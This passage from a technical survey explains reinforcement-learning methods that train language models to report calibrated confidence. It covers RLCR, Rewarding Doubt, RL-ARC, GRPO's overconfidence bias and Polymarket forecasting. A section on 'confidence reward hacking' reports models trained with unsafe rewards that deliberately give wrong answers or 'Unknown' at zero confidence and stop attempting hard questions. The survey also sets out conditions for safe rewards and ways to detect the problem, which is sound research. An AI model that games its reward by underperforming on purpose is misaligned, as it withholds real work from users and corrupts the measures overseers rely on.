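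One question was about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, with both useful paragraphs missing. After RLCR training, the model answered "French", wrote that the remaining text linked him to French and Italian films without giving his nationality, and gave a confidence of 40%.

The table shows results on 1,000 HotpotQA test questions, each given with both useful paragraphs. The classifiers, the probe and the answer probability all score answers from the model trained only for correctness. The last row is hypothetical.

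| | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Correctness-only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Classifier trained on log loss | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Classifier trained on Brier score | 63.0% | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
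| Always states 63% | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0 |

The correctness-only row matches what a model would score by stating 100% confidence every time. Its Brier score of 0.37 is 0.23 uncertainty plus 0.14 reliability, with zero resolution. RLCR lowered the score by 0.16. Stating 63% every time would have lowered it by 0.14, so most of the gain came from repairing the mapping and only about 0.02 from discrimination. As far as the test could measure, the mapping was fully repaired, because even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance on 1,000 questions.

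Two other results suggest that discrimination mattered more than 0.02 implies. On new questions with paragraphs removed as in training, the RLCR model was right 44% of the time. Stating 44% confidence on every question would have given a Brier score of 0.25, but the model scored 0.19, with an AUROC of 0.80. Missing paragraphs are a visible sign that a question is hard, and the model evidently learned to use it.

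The standard test questions also had a different mix of difficulty from the training questions. A model that had learned only to state 44% confidence would have been 18 points underconfident on them. The RLCR model stayed calibrated, as recalibrated model A does when the proportions of easy and hard questions change. The RLCR model's AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.69; model A's AUROC also falls when one kind of question disappears.

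Most of this improvement did not require reinforcement learning. Each classifier was a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers trained to predict, from the question and the full response, whether the answer was right. On HotpotQA, the classifiers came close to RLCR on every measure except ECE, though using them requires running two large models.

The probe, a linear classifier on the correctness-only model's final layer, did slightly worse than a constant, but the model still had information about its errors that its stated confidence did not express at all. The average probability it gave to the tokens of its answer had an AUROC of 0.72, higher than that of RLCR's reports. This probability was badly overconfident, because the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning and then writes it out with near certainty. But it ranked answers well, and recalibration might have corrected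 the overconfidence.

The gain in discrimination was smaller in other models. After RLCR, OLMo-2-7B had an AUROC of 0.58 and a Brier score of 0.24 on HotpotQA. It would have had the same Brier score if it had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence. Qwen3-8B had the same AUROC, but its Brier score was 0.28 and its ECE was 0.23, so RLCR had only partly repaired even its mapping.

### Mathematics problems

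Damani and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The untrained model's analyses of its own solutions were generic, so in one version they first fine-tuned it on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. These analyses went through the solutions step by step but included no confidence values. The table averages results over three sets of mathematics problems.

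| | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Either classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| RLCR after example analyses | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Stating each set's accuracy as the confidence for every answer would have scored about 0.18, and plain RLCR was barely better. The classifiers learned from the same kind of outcomes and discriminated much better, which shows that the solutions contained information missing from the RLCR model's reports. With the example analyses, the reports discriminated about as well as the classifiers. Outcome feedback alone seems to have been insufficient here, because a reward for the final number gives little guidance on how to check a solution.

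The example analyses lowered accuracy on unfamiliar subjects to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. The model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in its place. Adding a warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8% but lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.62.

### Six unfamiliar sets of questions

The HotpotQA-trained models also answered six kinds of questions not used in training. The table shows the RLCR model's results, with the correctness-only model's ECE for comparison.

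| Questions | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE, correctness-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | 41.5% | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 86.3% | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
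| Average | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The RLCR model's calibration was best where its accuracy was about 60% and worst on the hardest and easiest sets, a pattern known as the hard–easy effect. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence was at most 46% on SimpleQA and at least 61% on CommonsenseQA. If the model was mostly overconfident on SimpleQA and mostly underconfident on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 15 points higher on CommonsenseQA, while its accuracy was 79 points higher. That gives about 0.2 on Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's measure of sensitivity to difficulty, lower than the 0.37 of their untrained participants, although the two halves they compared covered the same topics and these two sets do not.

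The correctness-only model looked better calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because it was almost always certain and the questions were easy.

Always stating 44%, the RLCR model's accuracy on questions like those in training, would have given an average ECE of 0.24 and an average Brier score of 0.26 across the six sets. RLCR averaged 0.21 on both. Lowering confidence on all questions would therefore have achieved most of the improvement in ECE from 0.46. RLCR's Brier score and its AUROC of 0.68 show that some ability to distinguish correct from incorrect answers also carried over. The classifiers did worse. The one trained on log loss had an ECE of 0.24, a Brier score of 0.27 and an AUROC of 0.58, so on new subjects it was about as useful as always stating 44%.

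If only one answer to a question can be right, the confidences a model gives to different answers should add up to no more than 100%, so its confidence can be checked without relying on outcomes. The RLCR model's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar questions, although lower than the correctness-only model's. Puri and colleagues later extended the reward to several answers at once, each with its own confidence, and required the total to stay within 100% when only one could be right.

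### Why some of it carried over

Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR transfers better than a classifier because the model writes out its uncertainty, because it has to adjust its confidence as its accuracy improves during training, or because it uses the same internal representations to solve the problem and judge the solution. They did not test these explanations directly, but some of their other experiments are relevant.

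| | HotpotQA: Brier | HotpotQA: ECE | Unfamiliar sets: Brier | Unfamiliar sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| RLCR, no written analysis at test | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Correctness-only, then Brier reward for confidence | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Correctness-only, with written analysis at test | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Correctness-only | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

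The written analysis has the best support. Without it, the RLCR model did no better on unfamiliar questions than the constant 44%. But the model had always written an analysis in training, so leaving it out at test time may have hurt performance partly because the format was new. Training a model without the analysis from the start would be a fairer test.

In another experiment, Damani and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a response was correct, using either the RLCR model's responses with the confidence values deleted or the correctness-only model's responses, which had no analysis. Classifiers with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters did better when they had the analysis, but at seven billion parameters it made little difference. The analysis apparently spells out weaknesses that a more capable classifier can find in the solution anyway. The experiment used questions like those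 in training, so it doesn't show that the analysis helps with transfer.

The relevant comparison for whether confidence training benefits from accuracy changing at the same time is the model trained first on correctness alone, then with a Brier reward for only its analysis and confidence. Its answers no longer improved during the second stage. It learned a suitable overall level of confidence but was poor at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 on HotpotQA and 0.57 on the unfamiliar sets. This fits the explanation that changing accuracy helps, but Damani and colleagues point out that a model fresh from correctness-only training may be a bad starting point, since its responses vary less.

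Shared representations alone can't explain how well RLCR transferred. That same model used one set of representations for both tasks, and the linear probe took them as input, but neither transferred as well as RLCR. The probe's AUROC on the unfamiliar datasets was 0.53.

### Rewarding confidence while the answers stay fixed

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trains a model's confidence without training its answers. After the model answers a question, the training procedure treats the answer as fixed text, asks for a confidence from 0 to 10, and rewards only that number. With q as the confidence rescaled to between 0 and 1, the reward is log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). This is highest where p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which again gives q = p. The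 researchers keep q slightly away from 0 and 1, where a mistake would bring an infinite penalty.

They trained Llama 3 with eight billion parameters on TriviaQA. The table compares the trained model's reports with other signals from the same kind of model. Accuracy ranges from 59% to 63% because the methods use different prompts.

| | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.35 | 0.59 |
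| Probability of the answer | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| Trained probe | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Stated confidence after Rewarding Doubt | 0.02 | 0.86 |

The untrained model had informative signals that it did not report, and training removed most of this reporting loss. The trained model's reports discriminated slightly better than agreement did, whereas the reports in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment mostly only approached agreement's performance. One likely reason is that this reward, like Kapoor and colleagues' training, uses the outcome of each question separately. Training may also have changed the internal signal itself, which would reduce the extraction loss, but comparing reports can't show whether it did.

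Accuracy stayed the same here, so the good discrimination is also evidence against the idea that confidence has to follow changing accuracy. The starting point may matter more, since Bani-Harouni and colleagues began with a model that had not recently been trained on the task for correctness alone.

In other models the training improved discrimination more reliably than calibration:

| | ECE | AUROC | Probe's ECE | Probe's AUROC |
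|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.28 → 0.03 | 0.68 → 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.53 → 0.15 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.36 → 0.13 | 0.58 → 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.32 → 0.09 | 0.56 → 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.87 |

The smallest model ended with the best discrimination and the worst calibration. Its remaining error is the kind that recalibration can repair.

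Bani-Harouni and colleagues found a smaller benefit on new subjects. They trained the Llama 3 model only on TriviaQA, then tested it on CommonsenseQA and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

| | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA: untrained | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| CommonsenseQA: trained probe | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| CommonsenseQA: Rewarding Doubt | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| MedQA: untrained | 0.45 | 0.51 |
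| MedQA: trained probe | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| MedQA: Rewarding Doubt | 0.11 | 0.66 |

The model answered 72% of CommonsenseQA questions and 52% of MedQA questions correctly. Always stating 63%, its accuracy on TriviaQA, would have given an ECE of 0.09 on the first and 0.11 on the second, so the trained reports were no better calibrated on the new subjects than this constant. They separated right answers from wrong ones better than the untrained reports and the probe did, though much less well than on TriviaQA. As with RLCR, the trained reports transferred better than a separate readout of the model's internal state.

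### A second confidence for the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, tried to improve RLCR's calibration on unfamiliar questions. Their model states its confidence in its reasoning, u, as well as its confidence in its answer, q. The rewards are

right answer: 1 − (1 − q)² − 0.4(q − u)²
wrong answer: −q² − 0.15u².

The added terms discourage high confidence in an answer whose reasoning the model doubts, and high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. They also make the reward slightly improper. For a given q, the best u is 0.4pq / (0.4p + 0.15(1 − p)), and the best q is then slightly below p. When the true chance of being right is 50%, the best q is about 47%.

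Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics problems with each method. In every pair, the figure for RLCR comes first.

| | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Unfamiliar sets: ECE | Unfamiliar sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22, 0.18 | 0.58, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.16 | 0.54, 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.76, 0.83 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.66, 0.69 |
| Llama-8B | 0.29, 0.25 | 0.80, 0.81 | 0.28, 0.19 | 0.64, 0.64 |

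On unfamiliar questions, calibration improved in all three models, but discrimination improved only in Qwen3-8B. That model's discrimination also clearly improved on mathematics, where its Brier score fell from 0.17 to 0.13. The other two models changed mainly in the mapping.

A control experiment with Qwen2.5-7B supports this reading. When Lee and Lee randomly shuffled the trained model's confidence values among the questions, the Brier score on the unfamiliar sets rose only from 0.26 to 0.27 and the ECE from 0.16 to 0.19. They take the difference as evidence that RL-ARC did more than change the overall distribution of confidence. But RLCR's unshuffled values scored 0.28 and 0.20, slightly worse than even the shuffled RL-ARC values. Nearly all of the improvement over RLCR in this model came from a more suitable overall distribution of confidence.

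Most of the calibration gain came from the penalty on wrong answers. With only that penalty added, ECE on the unfamiliar sets was 0.15, compared with 0.20 when neither term was added. This is surprising, because the penalty applies only to u and doesn't change the best value of q. Perhaps a model that learns to state low confidence in its reasoning also states lower confidence in its answers.

### Different results from the same reward

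Lee and Lee's own run of RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B gave different results from the original. On held-out problems from Big-Math, which both groups used for training, their model had a low ECE of 0.03 but an AUROC of only 0.59. Its Brier score of 0.22 was what it would have earned by always stating 66% confidence, which was its accuracy. Damani and colleagues had reported an ECE of 0.05, an AUROC of 0.73 and a Brier score of 0.18. Lee and Lee's model mostly learned the base rate, while the original model also learned to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Both groups used the same reward and starting model, but they used different numbers of problems, and Lee and Lee sampled 8 responses per question where Damani and colleagues sampled 32.

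*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes using a Brier-type reward to train Qwen2.5-7B to predict its success while it carries out household tasks in a text-based simulation. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, depending on the exact reward, while its success rate was about 6%. Much of the improvement in ECE and Brier score came from learning this base rate. AUROC for predictions made early in the tasks also rose by 0.05 to 0.10.

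The effect on accuracy also varies, although under the theorem accuracy and calibration do not conflict at the optimum. Tan and colleagues tested the RLCR reward on a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and found accuracy within about two points of that from correctness-only training on four question sets. In Lee and Lee's experiments with Llama-8B, accuracy on mathematics was 52% after RLCR and 59% after correctness-only training.

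Sometimes the reward does not repair even the scale. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports training Qwen3-14B with an RLCR-style reward, in runs that were only lightly tuned. After 437 steps, the model still stated 91% to 93% confidence on average, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. Supervised training from the same starting point, with targets from a probe, lowered the ECE to 0.03, so the model was able to learn a better scale.

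The small incentive may be part of the problem. For an answer with a 75% chance of being right, lowering confidence from 92% to 75% raises the expected reward by only 0.03. At 92% confidence, the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer is 1.84, so chance differences in correctness can easily hide the benefit of better calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* points out that this kind of training also learns only from confidence values the model samples. If every response to a question states at least 90%, the rewards provide no evidence that 75% would have done better.

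## Rewards and update rules that create miscalibration

A proper scoring rule favors honest confidence, but training with one can still produce wildly overconfident forecasts. It can also lead a model to give deliberately wrong answers with perfectly calibrated confidence.

### Dividing by the spread of rewards

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a standard reinforcement-learning method for language models. It gives each response an advantage relative to the group of responses sampled for the same prompt:

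(reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Responses with positive advantages become more likely. The division gives every group advantages of similar size, whether its rewards differ a lot or a little.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division makes models overconfident about uncertain events. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and a model forecasts 60%, 70% and 80% in three responses. The reward is minus the squared error, as in the Brier score.

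| Forecast | Reward minus average, if it happens | Reward minus average, if not | Expected value | Expected value after the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.063 | 0.137 | −0.003 | −0.54 |
| 70% | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.11 |
| 80% | 0.057 | −0.143 | −0.003 | 0.43 |

The honest forecast has the highest expected advantage before GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, but the 80% forecast has the highest afterward. If the event happens, the three rewards range from −0.16 to −0.04 and have a standard deviation of 0.049. If it does not, they range from −0.64 to −0.36 and have a standard deviation of 0.114. GRPO therefore divides the penalty for overconfidence by a number more than twice as large as the one it uses for the gain.

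The same thing happens in general because every forecast in the group is scored against the same outcome. Let p be the event's true probability, and let σ₁ and σ₀ be the standard deviations of the rewards when the event happens and when it does not. By Bereket and Leskovec's approximation for large groups, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the weight on the event happening by 1/σ₁ and the weight on it not happening by 1/σ₀, so the model learns as if the odds of the event were p/σ₁ to (1 − p)/σ₀.

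If the forecasts cluster around some value m, a small change in a forecast changes the Brier reward by 2(1 − m) times as much if the event happens and by 2m times as much if it does not. The ratio σ₁/σ₀ is therefore about (1 − m)/m. Every smooth, strictly proper score gives this ratio, because otherwise honesty would not be optimal. The odds that training aims for are then

true odds × m/(1 − m).

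When the forecasts cluster around the correct 70%, these odds are 7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.4 to 1, which corresponds to 84%. When the forecasts reach 84%, the target moves to 93%, and it keeps moving toward 100%. At 95%, the rewards vary 19 times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence by a factor of 19 relative to the gain. Forecasts for events with a chance below 50% drift toward 0% in the same way. If the forecasts start out spread evenly over the scale, the two standard deviations are equal and there is no bias at first, but it appears as the model settles on an answer.

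### Forecasts at the extremes

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with a randomly chosen rate of "yes" answers. Their model was a table that learned how often to give each probability from 1% to 99% in each category. The reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. After training with GRPO, the model gave 99% for every category with a rate above 50% and 1% for every category with a rate below 50%.

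They also trained Qwen3-4B on results from real experiments. The model had to predict whether suppressing one gene in a cell would strongly affect a pattern of gene activity, which the prompt described by listing 15 marker genes. They tested it on suppressed genes that had not appeared in training.

| | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial questions, with the division | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% |
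| Artificial questions, without it | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% |
| Gene experiments, with the division | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Gene experiments, without it | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |

Models trained with PPO or RLOO, two other common algorithms, also produced calibrated forecasts. Neither algorithm divides by the standard deviation. PPO subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward, and RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses.

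Accuracy hardly changed because it depends only on whether a forecast is above or below 50%. AUROC fell because categories with rates of 55% and 95% now received the same forecast. If the true rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, forecasts equal to those rates have a Brier score of 0.167, while the extreme forecasts score 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Recalibrating the extreme forecasts to 25% and 75% would lower their score to 0.188. Recalibration would thus remove about three quarters of the increase in Brier score. The rest comes from lost discrimination, which recalibration can't restore. The outcome feedback contained enough information to estimate all 20 rates in the table, but the update rule discarded much of it.

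The gene results may overstate the harm in practice. Bereket and Leskovec tested all four models at the same late point in training, although the GRPO model's validation reward had begun to fall early. An engineer watching that reward would have stopped sooner. Bereket and Leskovec also point out that the calibrated forecasts don't show that the model's written reasoning handled uncertainty well.

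The derivation applies most directly to forecasting, where every response in the group is scored against the same event. On a quiz question, some sampled answers may be right and others wrong, which then causes most of the spread in rewards. If all the sampled answers agree, as is common after correctness-only training, they share an outcome and the same bias should appear.

### More than two outcomes

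Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to events with any number of possible outcomes. AlphaBet is a method for training a language model to search the news and forecast events. Let q(k) be the correct probability of outcome k given the evidence the model has found, and let σ(k) be the standard deviation of the rewards when k occurs. In large groups, the division changes the target from q(k) to a probability proportional to

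q(k) / σ(k).

GRPO also adds a small constant to σ(k) to avoid dividing by zero. The target is correct only if all the standard deviations are equal. If the more likely outcomes have smaller standard deviations, as in the 70% example, the forecast becomes too extreme. Otherwise it may become too flat, or probability may shift between outcomes in some other way. Overconfidence is therefore the usual result with two outcomes, but not inevitable with three or more.

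Whether a score is proper depends on how large its rewards are under one outcome compared with another. Multiplying all the rewards for one outcome by ten would change which forecast is best. But when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, that factor cancels, apart from the effect of the small constant in the denominator. GRPO with this division therefore produces nearly the same advantages for a proper score as for many improper ones.

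Ye and colleagues tested the effect by training GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, with and without the division. The table shows Brier scores on Brier's original scale, with unusable forecasts assigned the worst possible score.

| Training reward | With the division | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

In the Brier-score runs, the model trained with the division gave 121 unusable forecasts out of 3,188, compared with 3 for the other model, and the unusable forecasts account for about half of the gap. The log-score runs are the cleaner comparison because both models gave very few of them. The untrained model scored 0.731, so training on the log score with the division made the model's forecasts worse.

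Among usable forecasts, most of the damage was in reliability rather than resolution, and the accuracy of the top-ranked outcome did not differ significantly. The forecasts had become too extreme, but they apparently hadn't merged into two values as in Bereket and Leskovec's table, so recalibration should repair more of the damage here than it would there. The theorem describes a single update with the evidence held fixed, so it predicts the direction of the change but not the final calibration of an agent that chooses its own evidence.

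Subtracting the group's average reward, the other half of GRPO's formula, is usually harmless. Ye and colleagues prove that for a group of G responses it only multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G, provided each response's reward is independent of the other responses. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, study rewards that break this condition. They wanted a model's sampled answers to match the distribution of human opinions in a survey. A reward for this can give an answer points for its popularity and deduct points if another sampled answer is the same. With two samples, the deduction applies to both or to neither, so subtracting the average cancels it and leaves only the points for popularity. The model converged on the majority answer, and its squared error against the human distribution rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Crediting each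 answer with its effect on the whole group's reward lowered the error to 0.08.

### When a wrong answer earns more

A reward can also cause problems when the update rule follows it faithfully. Tan and colleagues trained models without the division, so their results isolate the effect of the reward. They studied what they call confidence reward hacking, in which a model deliberately gives a wrong answer because it can be certain that the answer is wrong.

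Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. If it gives its best answer and states 60% confidence, its expected Brier penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it writes nonsense and states 0% confidence, its penalty is 0.

| Reward | Best effort, 60% confidence | Deliberate error, 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −0.24 | 0 |
| Correctness plus log score | −0.07 | 0 |
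| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | 0.12 | 0 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 0.36 | 0 |

The last row is the RLCR reward, which provably avoids this problem. Doubling the weight on its Brier penalty brings the problem back. The expected reward for best effort is then 2p² − p, which is negative whenever the chance p of being right is below 50%. If the reward is correctness plus a log score, a deliberate error earns more than best effort whenever p is below about 65%.

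### Conditions for a safe reward

Write f(c) for the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) for the reward for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues set three conditions:

- As confidence rises, f increases and g decreases.
- For any given answer, the best confidence to state is the true chance that it is right.
- When confidence is honest, the expected reward rises with the chance of being right.

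They prove that the first condition follows from the second, which is strict properness. The third depends on the expected reward for an honest model, pf(p) + (1 − p)g(p). Its slope is f(p) − g(p), because the other terms in the derivative cancel for a proper score. So a right answer must always earn more than a wrong answer with the same confidence. Since f rises and g falls, it is enough to check that a right answer earns no less than a wrong one as confidence approaches zero.

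At zero confidence, the Brier score alone gives −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the wrong answer earns more. The RLCR reward gives 0 for both, so any larger weight on the Brier penalty would make the right answer earn less than the wrong one. Adding the log score to a correctness reward causes the same problem in theory at any weight, because the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero. In practice, a small weight and a minimum confidence avoid the problem. With a weight of about 0.19 and a minimum confidence of 0.5%, Tan and colleagues got accuracy close to that of correctness-only training.

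The minimum has to apply to the confidence itself. Ye and colleagues considered leaving the forecast unchanged and instead preventing the log score from falling below the score for a probability of 0.1%. This makes the score slightly improper, because when an outcome has a 0.05% chance, a forecaster gains about 0.0005 by reporting zero.

Tan and colleagues also show that every safe reward is equivalent, apart from added constants, to a set of quizzes. In each quiz, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering is worthwhile only if the model is at least 75% confident. The reward is the weighted sum of the model's scores over quizzes with every value of t, where the model answers a quiz if its stated confidence is at least t. The RLCR reward gives each quiz a weight of 2(1 − t), so quizzes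 with smaller penalties count more. A deliberate error can't earn more than 0 in any quiz, which is what the model would earn by abstaining.

### Experiments with unsafe rewards

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with several of these rewards. One set of questions was HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random, similar to the version Damani and colleagues used. The others included the mathematics collections DeepMath and Big-Math. The table shows accuracy after training.

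| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | Big-Math, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
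| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

By the end of training, models with unsafe rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On HotpotQA, doubling the Brier penalty reduced the number of correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. To give up selectively, the model must have had some ability to tell hard questions from easy ones, which it used to decide which questions to stop trying to answer.

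On DeepMath the same reward led the model to give up on everything, but on Big-Math it made almost no difference, even on hard problems with an average accuracy of 32%. That average may combine problems the model solves nearly every time with others it almost never solves, and giving up on the latter would barely lower its accuracy. The model may also never have sampled a deliberate error for training to reinforce. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when the behavior appears.

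### Rewards that lean toward over- or underconfidence

Safe rewards can still differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the RLCR reward penalizes 40% and 80% confidence equally. Tan and colleagues consider a range of other rewards, some of which penalize overconfidence more and others underconfidence. The table shows the expected reward lost to miscalibration for an answer with that 60% chance.

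| Reward | 40% confidence | 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier–log hybrid | 0.038 | 0.077 |

Overconfidence-4 belongs to a family of rewards that penalize overconfidence less heavily, and a matching family does the same for underconfidence. The hybrid reward is c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the model's confidence, so a confident mistake receives a large penalty.

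Every reward in the table except correctness-only has its optimum at exactly 60%, so the lean can matter only when training stops short of the optimum, as it usually does. Across three models and several sets of questions, Tan and colleagues found that average confidence relative to accuracy generally fell as they moved the reward toward the hybrid. The main exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many badly formatted responses distorted the accuracy figures. The lean may not be the only cause of the trend, because rewards near the correctness-only end also have smaller penalties overall, and a weak penalty may leave an overconfident model unchanged.

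Meeting the three conditions doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. The hybrid meets them all, but it led to only 33% accuracy on easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53% for correctness-only training. Its accuracy on the other question sets was close to normal. One possible reason for the low DeepMath result is that the hybrid gives little incentive to improve on hard questions. If an answer has a 10% chance of being right, raising that chance by one percentage point adds 0.010 to the expected reward under the correctness-only reward, 0.002 under RLCR and 0.001 under the hybrid.

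### Detecting each failure

The two failures leave nearly opposite traces in the data.

| | Division by the spread | Reward that favors errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About the same | Falls, often most on hard questions |
| ECE | Rises | Can fall to zero |
| Stated probabilities | Pile up near 0% and 100% | Wrong answers at 0% |
| Reward on new cases | Falls as training goes on | Can rise as training goes on |
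| Remedy | Subtract the average without dividing | Reward right answers at least as much as wrong ones at zero confidence |

The Brier score detects the overconfidence that the division causes, but it misses deliberate errors, because its uncertainty term falls to zero when no answers are right. Comparing the model's accuracy with that of a model rewarded only for correctness reveals these errors, but only if questions are separated by difficulty. Otherwise, gains on easy questions can hide losses on hard ones that the model has stopped trying to answer.

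## Reinforcement learning on real-world forecasts

A forecaster of real events can't change Murphy's uncertainty term, though a model answering quiz questions can. The term is the same for everyone who forecasts the same events, so any difference in their Brier scores must come from reliability or resolution.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. For each question, they picked a random date on which the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned and stated a probability, and its reward was the negative of its squared error. It trained on the questions once, in date order. In a second experiment, they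 added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

The training mainly used two algorithms that don't divide by the spread of rewards: ReMax, which subtracts an estimate of the expected reward, and a modified version of GRPO. Standard GRPO does divide by the spread, which pushes forecasts toward the extremes. A model trained with it put 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 8% without the division.

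The table shows results on 1,265 later questions. A missing or unreadable forecast counted as 0.25, the penalty for saying 50%.

| | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| ReMax, 10,000 questions | 0.199 | 0.067 |
| ReMax, all questions, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Modified GRPO, all questions | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
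| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The best model's Brier score was 12% lower than the untrained model's. The probability course improved human volunteers' scores by about as much in its best year. The best model was significantly more accurate than o1, but the market was far more accurate than both.

### Calibration or discrimination?

Turtel and colleagues did not split their Brier scores into reliability and resolution, but the expected calibration error (ECE) limits what the split can be. Reliability averages the squares of the gaps that ECE averages. An average of squares is never below the square of the average, and no squared gap exceeds that gap times the largest one. Therefore

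ECE² ≤ reliability ≤ ECE × largest gap.

The Brier scores of the best trained model and the market still differ by 0.039, and most of that difference is probably due to discrimination. Reliability is at least 0.004 for the model and at least 0.002 for the market. For miscalibration to explain half of the difference, the model's reliability would have to be at least 0.021. The model's ECE, its average gap over ten equal groups of about 126 forecasts, was only 0.062, so its largest gap would have to be at least 0.021/0.062, or 34 percentage points. Chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated forecaster an ECE of about 0.03 on this test, so the true gaps were probably smaller than measured.

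The cause of the gain from training is less clear. Better calibration could explain half of the 0.025 improvement only if the untrained model was off by at least 18 points in one of the ten groups, which is quite possible for an overconfident model.

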